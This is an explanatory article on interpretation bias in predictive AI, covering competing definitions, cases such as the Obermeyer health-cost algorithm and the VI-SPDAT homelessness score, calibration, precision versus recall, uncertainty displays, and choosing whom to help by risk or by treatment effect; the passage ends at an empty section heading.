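# Interpretation bias: getting from an AI prediction to a justified decision

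## What interpretation bias means

In AI research, interpretation bias is a mismatch between the information a model produces and the information its user takes from it or needs. The user may be a person, such as a nurse who sees a risk score, or software that takes the score as an input. The mismatch can occur even when the model is accurate. Hospitals, banks, employers and courts all use predictive models, and someone in each has to turn a number about a case into a decision.

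Developers build a predictive model from records of past cases. For each case, the records contain some inputs (say, a patient's age, diagnoses and earlier admissions) and an outcome that someone wrote down (whether the patient came back to hospital). A learning algorithm searches for a function that predicts the recorded outcome, called the *target variable*, from the inputs. The developers then apply that function to new cases, where nobody knows the outcome yet. The function produces a *score*, which is a number or category, usually an estimated probability. A readmission score of 60% is an estimate that this patient has a 60% chance of the outcome in the records, which may well differ from what the user wants to know about.

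### Prediction, recommendation and decision

In *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission distinguishes several kinds of AI output. A *prediction* is an estimate of an unknown value from known values. A *recommendation* suggests a specific action, product or service; one of the Commission's examples is a candidate to hire, whom a human will then evaluate. If an employer applied such recommendations automatically, they would become *decisions*. The Commission calls an AI output a decision only when it is fully automated. In ordinary use, "decision" also covers the more common case in which a person decides after seeing a prediction or a recommendation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, has separate headings for prediction, decision and action. The distinction between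 decision and action matters because a hospital can decide to phone a patient and never get through.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes a loan model that gives each applicant a number between 0 and 1. The team behind it might sort those numbers into buckets (low risk of default, unsure, high risk) or convert them into advice to lend or not to lend. To convert them into advice, someone has to choose a cutoff, and a sensible choice depends on how bad a default is compared with turning away a customer who would have paid. A loan officer who sees only "do not lend" therefore gets someone else's judgment of that tradeoff along with the prediction, perhaps without knowing it.

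### Danks and London's definition

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the broadest definition of bias. It uses the word in an older, neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, and the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. For example, the paper cites figures in which women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers. This deviates from the population statistics, but whether it also deviates from a moral standard depends on further facts and on which moral standard one applies. On this view, calling an algorithm biased is uninformative until the critic names the standard.

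Danks and London then sort algorithmic bias by where it enters:

1. *Training data.* A self-driving car that learns only from Pittsburgh roads will pick up Pittsburgh's driving customs, which is a problem if its makers intend it for the whole United States.
2. *Algorithmic focus.* The algorithm uses information it should not use, such as a legally protected characteristic, or ignores information that is statistically relevant.
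3. *Algorithmic processing.* The method itself leans one way. Developers often choose this on purpose, because a statistically biased estimator can be more reliable on small samples.
4. *Transfer context.* People take the system outside its intended setting, as when an American self-driving car goes to Britain, or a research hospital's algorithm goes to a rural clinic with fewer resources.
5. *Interpretation.* The user, or the larger system around the algorithm, misinterprets the algorithm's outputs or functioning.

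They define the last item more precisely as a mismatch, "even within the intended context of operation", between the information an algorithm produces and the information needed by the person or system that uses the output. The quoted phrase separates interpretation bias from transfer context bias. The mismatch can occur even when a model is working as its developers designed it, in the right hospital and with the right sort of patients.

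The definition covers two distinct situations. A user may misunderstand the output, or she may understand it and find that it lacks what she needs. In the second case, a problem arises only if she proceeds as though the output were enough.

Danks and London briefly mention the habit of reading regression coefficients as causal strengths, but their more practical example is an automated monitoring system that has to decide where to direct its limited surveillance resources. One component gives each individual a "surveillance value", which could express uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that they are doing something worth watching right now, or their similarity to people in a large historical database of bad actors. If a high value means uncertainty about identity, the obvious response is to get a better picture. If it means that wrongdoing is probably under way, there may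 be a case for sending someone. Similarity to people in an old database doesn't support either response very well. Even if the component computes its value correctly and the system follows its own rules, the result can still be wrong by statistical, moral or legal standards because those rules treat the value as a measure of something else.

Because Danks and London treat bias as neutral, they allow that a user might introduce an interpretation bias deliberately. A user is sometimes right not to take a score at face value. If an algorithm relies on information it should not use, and nobody can fix it, the user can compensate by not acting on the output alone.

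### A narrower definition and an overlapping one

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term more narrowly. The glossary of its report *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) defines interpretation bias as what can happen when "users interpret algorithmic outputs according to their internalized biases and views". This would include a judge who already thinks young defendants are dangerous and treats a middling risk score as proof. It would exclude the surveillance system, because software has no internalized views, and an unprejudiced nurse who misreads an ambiguous label. The NIST definition covers one cause of the mismatch. The wider definition is more useful for tracing how a prediction becomes a decision, because many of the misreadings along the way have nothing to do with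 prior opinions about the people concerned.

Suresh and Guttag have a neighbouring concept, *deployment bias*, which arises when the problem a model is intended to solve does not match the way people actually use it. They also give it a simple formal shape. In slightly simplified notation, let *f* be the model, *x* a new case, and *z* any outside information that bears on the decision. The real-world decision *d* is then

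*d* = *h*( *f*(*x*), *z* )

where *h* stands for whatever a person or institution does to get from the model's output to a decision. Developers typically build and evaluate *f* as though it operated alone. Deployment bias arises when *h* brings in behaviour that they did not expect, and it is difficult to deal with because *h* usually belongs to a court, a hospital or a person and not to the development team.

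Their example is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit a future crime, which courts may then use to help set the length of a sentence. Danks and London would presumably call this transfer context bias, since sentencing lies outside the tool's purpose. If a judge used the same tool for its proper purpose but mistook a risk of any new arrest for a risk of violence, that would be interpretation bias, and deployment bias covers both cases.

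Clinical psychologists use "interpretation bias" for something else again, the tendency to read ambiguous situations as threatening or negative.

### Algorithmic bias or user error?

Danks and London class interpretation bias as a form of algorithmic bias, though they accept that one might describe it simply as user error, as when a doctor misunderstands a number. They think the situation is often more complex, because developers are rarely able to specify exactly what their model's output means in every context. Where the developer hasn't specified the meaning, there is no definite meaning for the user to get wrong. The idea that bias can arise in the context of use also predates the current generation of AI. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Friedman and Nissenbaum already had a category for such bias in computer systems in 1996, which they called "emergent" bias.

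The education researchers Zhai and Krajcik take the opposite view in *Pseudo AI Bias* (2022). They worry that loose accusations of bias feed a fear of AI that will keep useful tools from the people who already benefit least from technology. They hold that a real bias must be a systematic deviation from the truth with a tendency for or against something. They find it "misleading" to blame the AI for problems that come from how people operate a model or read its output. One of their categories, "disconnected interpretations of labels", is nearly the same as interpretation bias. It covers cases where the user gives the prediction a different meaning from the one in the training data.

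Zhai and Krajcik's main example of interpretation bias gives their account little support. It is a commercial system for identifying high-risk patients that was trained on past medical expenses. Expenses reflect what patients can afford as well as how ill they are, and Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients with the same score. Zhai and Krajcik attribute this to doctors who misinterpret the score as a measure of illness. But the output was labelled a "risk score", so a doctor who read it as a measure of risk was following the label. Zhai and Krajcik themselves report that Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the problem, attributed it to the developers' choice of target variable and showed that changing the target reduced the bias.

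Their argument about responsibility is stronger. A user who ignores clear documentation of what a score means has made an error, and it would be strange to call that a flaw in the algorithm. Yet their proposed remedies include professional certification for users and guidance customised to each application, and only someone who knows the model's target variable, usually the developer, can write that guidance. So the disagreement is partly about the word "bias", and in practice the two camps would ask for some of the same things. "User error" is a poor description where nobody stated what the score means, and a worse one where the "user" is another program.

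*Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* presents a case study of COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It traces reliance on the score to the surrounding institution, particularly limited opportunities to contest a score and unequal liability, rather than blaming the algorithm or cognitive deficits in individual users. If that is right, training judges to read scores correctly would leave part of the problem in place.

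### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Interpretation bias is easy to confuse with two better-known failures. *Automation bias* is following a system's output despite available information showing that it is wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a system's output even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *AI bias*, group overtrust and undertrust as bias *towards* AI, which they distinguish from bias *in* AI. Both failures concern how much weight a person gives to an output, which researchers have studied in many experiments.

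A person can misread a score without following a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. A nurse might see a readmission score of 60% and take it as the chance that extra care would keep the patient out of hospital. The score is correct, she accepts it, and her trust in the model may match its accuracy, but she has mistaken the risk of readmission for the benefit of extra care. A doctor can also show automation bias without misreading a score, by understanding exactly what it means but following it against plain evidence in the patient's chart.

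People can misread a prediction as the nurse did without having any particular attitude to machines. Interviewees in research for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* (CRDM is clinical reasoning and decision making) cautioned that clinicians' mental shortcuts may be inaccurate for a new type of information such as an AI prediction. Schwartz and colleagues list another pattern, *selective adherence*, in which decision-makers adopt algorithmic advice when it matches their existing beliefs and stereotypes. This is close to interpretation bias in the NIST sense, but it concerns whether people accept the advice rather than what they think it means.

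### The follow-up example

This example of the problem uses a fictitious hospital and invented numbers. The hospital discharges 1,000 patients, and a model scores each patient's risk of readmission. The hospital also runs a follow-up programme, in which staff keep in touch with patients after they go home. The 1,000 patients fall into three groups.

| Group | Patients | Readmission risk without follow-up | Readmission risk with follow-up |
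|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 57% |
| B | 200 | 30% | 15% |
| C | 700 | 4% | 3% |

The model's score is the risk without follow-up, and in this example it is correct. Without any follow-up, the hospital could expect 60 readmissions from group A, 60 from group B and 28 from group C, or 148 in all. The figures in the last column are assumed for the example. An ordinary readmission model does not output them, so a real hospital would have to find them some other way.

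Now a member of staff opens the file of a patient in group A and sees "60%", without the table. Here is some of what she still does not know:

- What counted as a readmission in the records? A planned return for treatment and an emergency are very different events.
- Do about 60 in 100 patients with this score really come back, at this hospital and this year?
- Is 60% the risk if the hospital does nothing, or the risk under the care that past patients happened to receive?
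- How much would the follow-up programme lower it?
- How bad is a readmission compared with the cost of the programme, and who goes without if this patient takes a place?
- Which facts about the patient pushed the score up, and would changing any of them help?
- Does she know something about the patient that the model does not take into account?
- If the hospital offers the place to someone else, what reason can it give this patient?

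## Reading the score

The first two questions on that list are about the number itself. The member of staff can't answer either from the score alone, and a reasonable guess can be badly wrong.

### What the number counts

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, scores homeless people from 1 to 10 when they seek housing help. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024), the score combines three models, which each estimate the chance of one event in the 12 months after the assessment: a stay in jail, a hospital stay for a behavioural health problem, or four or more visits to an emergency room. The two medical events count only if Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for them. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20, and the county groups the three scores into bins, adds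 them up and converts the total into tenths of the population. A 10 therefore does not mean that the person will almost certainly stay homeless, as a newcomer to the job might assume.

A 10 means the person ranks in the top tenth on a mixture of three risks, and continued homelessness isn't one of them. It doesn't mean a 100% chance of anything, and a person with a 10 doesn't necessarily face twice the risk of a person with a 5. Someone without Medicaid who went to the emergency room every month would not register on the third measure.

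Readers can easily mistake a rank for a probability. Suppose the hospital in the follow-up example displayed percentiles. Patients in group B would be between the 70th and 90th percentiles, because 700 patients have lower scores and 100 have higher ones, but their risk of readmission is 30%. A nurse who read "80th percentile" as an 80% risk would overestimate the risk by 50 percentage points.

The reader also needs to know what period a score covers, because a patient with a 60% risk of coming back within a month is very different from one with a 60% risk of coming back within five years. Some tools also cover more than one event. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe the pretrial tools that many American judges use, which predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. If a tool merged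 the two into a single score, the judge could not tell whether a high score meant that the defendant was likely to forget a court date or to commit a crime, and a text-message reminder might help only with the first.

### When the target variable is not the real need

Even a user who knows exactly what the model predicts may care about something else. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between the recorded outcome and what the user cares about the *construct gap*. Its example is a child abuse hotline, where a call worker listens to a report and decides whether to send a social worker to the home. She has to judge whether the child is at risk, but the models in use predict whether the authorities will take the child from the home and into foster care.

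Removal is a sign of serious risk, but an agency can often help a child without splitting up the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that models trained on removals missed some cases that call workers treated as high risk. They also worry that if workers come to look for the cases that end in removal, the agency may neglect children whom other help would protect, and families may come to see it as an adversary.

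De-Arteaga and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on past expert decisions wherever the experts appear to agree, and on the recorded outcome elsewhere. This significantly improved precision on the cases that the removal target had missed. The remedy relies on experts being right when they agree. The researchers accept that experts may agree because they share a prejudice, and that the data alone can't rule this out.

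The best-documented gap of this kind is in the health-cost algorithm, the case in which Zhai and Krajcik blame the doctors. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted, and the patients' later health and costs. Outside researchers rarely get this access. A large academic hospital used the scores to choose patients for a care management programme, which offered extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th, it sent their doctors information and asked the doctors to consider the programme.

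Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score, in a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

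Yet the algorithm accurately predicted what it was designed to predict, the next year's medical costs. Black and White patients with the same score cost roughly the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients, although everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, time off work and distrust of doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

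The paper's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. It replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no real model has in advance. The figure therefore measures how large the gap was, and a hospital shouldn't expect a new model with a better target to close all of it.

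A second experiment is a better guide. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different targets and looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores on each. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. With the second model, the hospital would have had to accept a weaker prediction of spending, since the top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% under the first. Neither model shows whether the sickest patients are also the ones the programme would help most.

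Cost was an understandable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and the rest of the industry used the same target. Doctors can see the patient's chart, but they barely made up for the difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the gap between these figures is well within chance on the paper's own test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have produced 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on things like which practice a patient attended, so this doesn't prove that doctors misread the score, but it suggests that a hospital can't count on them to correct it.

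### The VI-SPDAT

Some scores have no clear target variable. The Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) is a questionnaire for people who are homeless. It isn't a machine learning model, but caseworkers across the United States have had to interpret its output as they would a model's. According to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), it has 34 items, mostly yes-or-no, and produces a score from 0 to 17. A higher score means greater "vulnerability", which is not the probability of any named event.

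Los Angeles policy recommended permanent supportive housing for people who scored 12 or more, and rapid rehousing, a lighter form of help, for people who scored 7 or less. Those in between could get either. One more "yes" answer could change what the city recommended, although staff who discussed a case could decide that the score misrepresented the person.

Evidence that the score predicted anything useful is mixed. Cheng and colleagues report a 2018 analysis by Allegheny County, which then used the VI-SPDAT. The scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, and the tool was poor at finding the people at greatest risk of harm. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022) cites one study in which the youth version did predict returns to homelessness and another, on single adults, that found the opposite. It also cites at least three studies that found racial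 disparities, and work suggesting that people's answers vary with the interviewer.

In Allegheny County, White clients tended to get higher VI-SPDAT scores than Black clients. Cheng and colleagues found no racial gap in help among people with the same score. Staff seem to have applied the scores even-handedly, but White clients got help more often because their scores were higher.

In December 2020, OrgCode, the consultancy that co-created the VI-SPDAT, called in *The Time Seems Right* for the sector to build something fairer and phase the tool out gradually, because too many local systems depended on it for an immediate stop. OrgCode explained its reasons in a later message, much of which is a complaint about interpretation bias. The VI-SPDAT was meant for triage, with a proper assessment to follow, and its score was meant to be one piece of information among several when matching a person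 to housing. OrgCode points out that communities treated the score as the decision even though the tool's name contains the words "Decision Assistance Tool".

This defence is partly right, but misuse can't explain the Allegheny result, because a score that doesn't identify the people at greatest risk is a poor guide to triage too. OrgCode also made misuse easy by letting anyone download the tool for free without training, which it now calls potentially a mistake. It agrees with critics that it never designed the tool with racial equity in mind. Federal rules added to the pressure to use the tool, because they required local homelessness systems to use some assessment tool and this one was already available.

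Getting rid of a familiar score takes years. Hennepin County's *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used* (2020) records a vote to drop the score nine months before OrgCode's announcement. CAEH, a Canadian alliance against homelessness, said OrgCode's support would stop at the end of 2022. Yet the Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care did not introduce a replacement until May 2025 (*Common Assessment Tool Transition Announcement*, 2025). Los Angeles kept the score, but *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) explains that it now helps determine who is eligible and no longer sets the order of the queue. In *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science*, Rice and Young (2025) describe a three-year project to revise the city's tool around countable outcomes: incarceration, hospitalisation, psychiatric holds and death.

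Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT with its 1-to-10 score in 2020. The new scores look similar across racial groups, but Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the racial gap in help had narrowed. They attribute this partly to eligibility rules and partly to a backup questionnaire, built from VI-SPDAT questions, that staff use when the county has too little data about a person. Staff used the backup about twice as often for White clients. The county posts whichever of the two scores is higher, so even a reader who understands the main score needs to know which one she is looking at.

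### What calibration does and does not guarantee

Suppose the event is clear and it is the right one. The next question is whether the probabilities are accurate. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Writing *S* for the score and *Y* = 1 for a case in which the outcome occurs, the condition is

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*

for every score *s* that the model gives. Of the patients with a score of 60%, about 60 in 100 come back. In the follow-up example the model meets this condition exactly.

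The condition depends on which outcome *Y* stands for. Obermeyer and colleagues use a related test, which checks whether Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. The algorithm passed when the outcome was cost but failed when it was health. A vendor who calls a model "well calibrated" without naming the outcome has therefore said very little about it.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee anything about a single person. Three models could score the hospital's 1,000 patients differently and all be perfectly calibrated. The first gives the scores in the table, 60%, 30% and 4%. The second can't distinguish group A from group B, so it gives all 300 of those patients their average risk, 40%, and gives the other 700 patients 4%. The third gives every patient the hospital average, 14.8%. A patient in group A therefore gets a score of 60%, 40% or 14.8%, depending on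 which model the hospital uses.

The first model's score also may not be the best estimate for a particular patient. Suppose half the patients in group B live alone and have a 45% risk, while the other half live with family and have a 15% risk. The group's average is still 30%, so the model is still calibrated, but a nurse who knows that her patient lives alone would be right to think 30% is too low for him.

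In a new population, even the averages can be wrong. Suppose a second hospital, with better clinics nearby, installs the same model, and only half as many patients come back at each score. The patients are still in the correct order, but those with a score of 30% now have a risk of 15%, and the staff can't see this on the screen.

Liu and colleagues argue that this sort of mismatch is normal. Many organisations lack the data or staff to build their own model, so they buy one developed on other people, and the vendor's accuracy figures may not hold for the people they use it on. Their example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Those figures measure how well the model finds cases, not its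 calibration, but they illustrate why a hospital should test a purchased model on its own patients.

As a basic check, the hospital can count how many past patients with scores near 60% were readmitted. Among 100 such patients, about 50 to 70 readmissions would be consistent with a true risk of 60%. Among ten, three to nine would be, so a sample that small tests very little. The count is also hard to interpret if the hospital has been giving some of those patients extra care.

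### What a "high risk" flag means

Many systems hide the probability and show a category. Suppose the hospital flags every patient whose score is above 25% as "high risk". (How to choose that cutoff is a separate matter.) The flag covers groups A and B. If nobody receives follow-up, the 1,000 patients divide like this:

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "high risk" | 120 | 180 | 300 |
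| Not flagged | 28 | 672 | 700 |
| Total | 148 | 852 | 1,000 |

Two percentages describe how well the flag works, and they have the same numerator.

- Of the 300 flagged patients, 120 come back. That is 40%, which statisticians call the *positive predictive value* or *precision*.
- Of the 148 patients who come back, 120 had a flag. That is 81%, the *sensitivity* or *recall*.

A manager who reads that the tool "identifies 81% of readmissions" may tell the ward that a flagged patient has an 81% chance of coming back. The true figure is 40%. This mistake confuses the share of readmitted patients who were flagged with the share of flagged patients who were readmitted. The two sound alike, but 81% is 120 patients out of all those readmitted, while 40% is the same 120 out of all those flagged.

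The gap widens as the outcome gets rarer. If the risks in the example were a tenth as large (6%, 3% and 0.4%) and the cutoff were lowered to 2.5%, the flag would cover the same 300 patients and still include 81% of those who come back. But only 12 of the 300, or 4%, would come back. A reader who confused the two percentages would overstate a flagged patient's risk about twentyfold.

Readers can make the same error in the other direction with the sepsis figures. A nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely this patient is to have sepsis, and neither published figure gives that probability. If 5 in 100 patients had sepsis (an assumed rate), fewer than 2 of the model's 18 alerts would be for patients with sepsis, so roughly nine in ten alerts would be false.

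People who understand both kinds of percentage can still disagree over which one matters. Zhai and Krajcik recount the dispute over COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. Its scores were about equally accurate for Black and White defendants, but Black defendants were about twice as likely to get a wrong "higher risk" label. Zhai and Krajcik conclude that the tool did what the courts needed, and that no tool could equalise both measures while the two groups' rearrest rates differed. They are right about the mathematics, but a judge deciding how far to trust a "high risk" label needs the first measure, while a defendant who would never have reoffended has good reason to care about the second. In the follow-up example, the second measure is 21%, because 180 of the 852 patients who do not come back are flagged.

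The word "high" also has no fixed value. In this example it starts at 25%. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, automatic identification started at the 97th percentile, whatever cost that represented. The flag also gives the same label to patients with a 60% risk and patients with a 30% risk. The average risk for flagged patients is 40%, which matches neither group.

### How people read numbers and displays of uncertainty

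Categories are popular partly because people tend to simplify numbers anyway. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store a number both as an exact figure, say 0.66, and as rougher "gists", such as "good" or "better than the last one". The gists depend on what the reader already knows. On this theory, a nurse who sees "60%" may well remember "probably coming back", and one who sees "30%" may remember "probably fine", even though 30% is twice the hospital's average.

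The study asked people to try software that builds predictive models and then rate their experience. Those who did better on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking reported understanding the output better. However, the regressions included only 38 people, and the study measured how well they thought they understood. People who misread a score often feel that they understand it. The strongest predictor of reported understanding was which software people had used, which gives some hope that designers can help readers of every ability.

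One way to help people interpret a prediction is to show how uncertain it is. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* with 190 people, half recruited online and half mainly students and researchers. Each person saw the floor area and number of bedrooms of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and guessed the monthly rent of each. They then saw a model's estimate and could revise their guess. The study collected 1,330 responses.

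The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five displays. One group saw the model's estimate alone. The other four groups also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were. The curve was either a narrow bell, a wide bell, a lopsided hump or a shape with two peaks. In the two-peaked curve, the model's estimate lay in the dip between the peaks, so according to the curve the estimate itself was an unlikely rent.

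People who saw any curve ended up closer to the model than people who saw none, by $49 on average. This held even for the wide and two-peaked curves, although one would expect people to follow the model when the curve was narrow and trust their own judgement more when it was wide. Participants with a strong background in machine learning did follow the model most closely when the curve was narrow, but there was no clear pattern among everyone else. Living in or near Cambridge improved people's first guesses but made no significant difference to how closely they agreed with the model in the end.

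The finding is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to move. The apartments were hypothetical, so the experiment could measure agreement with the model but not accuracy. Participants had seen the model miss one rent by $510 in the practice round, so even the wide curves, with a standard deviation of $250, may have reassured them. The differences among the five displays taken together were only marginally significant, and between 8 and 15 of the machine learning experts saw each display. Still, a hospital that adds uncertainty bands to get staff to question shaky scores could find that they question all scores less.

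Other experiments have been kinder to uncertainty displays. McGrath and colleagues review several, and report which displays did better without giving the size of the gain:

| Experiment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roulston and colleagues (2006) | Deciding when to salt roads, from a snow forecast | Error bars could raise profits; adding explicit probabilities brought no further gain |
| Kirschenbaum and colleagues (2014) | Detecting submarines | A spatial display brought non-experts almost up to the level of experts |
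| Greis and colleagues (2016) | A farming game that depends on the weather | People earned more with uncertainty estimates, and a simple display beat the full distribution |
| Fernandes and colleagues (2018) | Catching a bus | People improved over time with every display; quantile dotplots gave the most consistent results |

A *quantile dotplot* shows a probability distribution as a fixed number of countable dots instead of a curve, with each dot standing for an equal share of the probability. If a plot of a bus's predicted arrival time has 20 dots, and 3 of them lie before the time a rider reaches the stop, she has a 15% chance of missing the bus.

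Most of these tasks had a payoff, so the researchers could tell whether people chose well, not just whether they obeyed. That makes them better evidence than the rent experiment that a display helps. The bus riders also had many attempts to learn from, whereas a nurse rarely finds out soon, or at all, whether a particular score was a good guide.

Showing uncertainty seems to affect trust differently depending on the display and the circumstances. Leffrang and Müller (2021) showed people forecasts of how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy. People were less willing to follow the model when the uncertainty was more prominent, which is the opposite of the rent result. Zhou and colleagues (2017) found that intervals around an estimate increased trust, but only when people had little else to think about, which is probably uncommon on a hospital ward.

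A curve over possible rents shows which outcomes might occur, but a readmission either happens or doesn't, so the 60% already measures uncertainty about the outcome. A band around it, such as "60%, probably between 50% and 70%", adds a second kind of uncertainty, about how precisely the developers have estimated the 60%. Readers who struggle to understand the 60% may not benefit from the band.

A plain sentence might be more useful to the member of staff reading the file: "Of 100 patients discharged from this hospital with this score, about 60 return as an emergency within 30 days if they get no follow-up." It specifies the event, the people, the period and the care they receive, and it makes clear which group the percentage refers to. None of these experiments compared a sentence like that with a bare "60%", so the case for it rests only on logic for now.

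## Working out what an action would change

Suppose the member of staff knows what the 60% counts and that it is accurate, and she has one free place on the programme. The 60% describes what happens without the programme, and it would be the same if the programme were useless. So even though no group is in more danger than that of the patient in front of her, this alone doesn't justify giving him the place.

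*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with almost the same numbers. Extra care might make no difference to a patient with a 60% risk of readmission. Or it might lower his risk to 50% while lowering another patient's from 30% to 10%, and a hospital with one place might then prefer the other patient. The patients at highest risk may not benefit most, even though their risk has further to fall, but many readmission programmes assume that they will.

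### Two possible outcomes for each patient

Statisticians describe the effect of an action by giving each person two *potential outcomes*. *Y*(0) is what would happen without the action and *Y*(1) is what would happen with it. In the follow-up example, 1 means the patient is readmitted and 0 means he isn't. If *Y*(0) = 1 and *Y*(1) = 0, follow-up keeps him out of hospital. If both are 1, he is readmitted with or without follow-up, and if both are 0, he isn't readmitted in either case. Follow-up can also cause a readmission (*Y*(0) = 0 and *Y*(1) = 1), for instance if a nurse hears something worrying on the phone and sends him to hospital.

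Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, because he either gets follow-up or doesn't. Researchers therefore work with averages over people who share the same recorded characteristics, *X*:

baseline risk = E[*Y*(0) | *X*]

treatment effect = E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*]

Here E stands for the average. Liu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which suits a good outcome such as finding a job. Readmission is a bad outcome, so with the order used here, a positive effect means that the action helps. The effect of follow-up is 3 percentage points in group A, 15 in group B and 1 in group C.

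The same average effect can come from different effects on individual patients. The 15 points in group B might mean that follow-up keeps 30 of the 200 patients out of hospital and does nothing for the rest, or that it keeps 40 out and brings back 10 who would have stayed at home.

### Choosing by risk or by effect

Liu and colleagues compare two rules for deciding whom to help. The *risk rule* is to act when the baseline risk is above a threshold *t*:

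E[*Y*(0) | *X*] > *t*

The *effect rule* is to act when the treatment effect is above a threshold:

E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*] > *t*

When places are limited, the number of places determines the threshold. If the only aim is to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible, the effect rule is the right one.

Suppose the hospital has 100 places. Under the risk rule, they all go to patients in group A, and the programme prevents 3 readmissions. Under the effect rule, they all go to patients in group B, and the programme prevents 15. The table below also shows the results with more places, and the expected results if the hospital chose patients at random.

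| Places | Prevented by the risk rule | Prevented by the effect rule | Prevented by a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| 200 | 18 | 30 | 8 |
| 300 | 33 | 33 | 12 |

With 100 places, the risk rule does slightly worse than the lottery. With 300, the hospital can take everyone in groups A and B, so it chooses the same people under either rule. The choice of rule matters most when places are scarce, which is also when hospitals are most likely to use a score.

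These numbers are invented, but something similar happened with real students. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed randomised trials in which the City University of New York texted and emailed students to remind them to renew their federal financial aid applications. The 2017 trial included 25,167 students, half of whom were randomly chosen to get the reminders. The reminders raised the share who renewed by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

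The researchers then used the trial data to estimate what would have happened if the university had reminded only half the students, using different rules to choose them. They tested each rule on students whose data they had not used to build it. With no reminders, 36.5% would have renewed on time. Reminding the half who were least likely to renew on their own, and so seemed to need help most, would have raised this to about 38.5%. That is less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone, while reminding a random half would have achieved about half of that gain. Reminding the half with the largest estimated effects would have raised the rate to 41.2%.

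The likely explanation is that a text message is a small push, which helps a student who was already close to filing but does little for one who wasn't. Some of the students had also dropped out by then, and reminders had less effect on them. Athey and colleagues don't claim this pattern holds everywhere, and a more intensive programme might well do most for students who are furthest behind.

Marafino and colleagues studied a real programme like the one in the follow-up example. Kaiser Permanente, a health system, introduced it at its 21 hospitals in Northern California in 2016 and 2017. Staff phone patients after discharge if their predicted risk of readmission or death within 30 days is at least 25%, and more often if it is at least 45%. An earlier analysis had suggested that the programme worked but was somewhat less effective for patients at higher risk. Marafino and colleagues estimated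 that choosing patients by the programme's predicted effect on them, rather than by their risk, could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions per year.

That estimate is less secure than the one from New York because it comes from comparing patients before and after the programme began, without random assignment. The programme was also meant only for patients at or above 25%, so there is little direct evidence of its effect on patients below that threshold.

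Liu and colleagues describe a third case, an American programme for people claiming unemployment benefits. It scored claimants from 1 to 20 on their risk of using up their benefits or staying on them for a long time, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. In 2003, Black and colleagues found that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. If so, the score was little better than random selection for finding the people who would benefit.

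### What a regression coefficient does not measure

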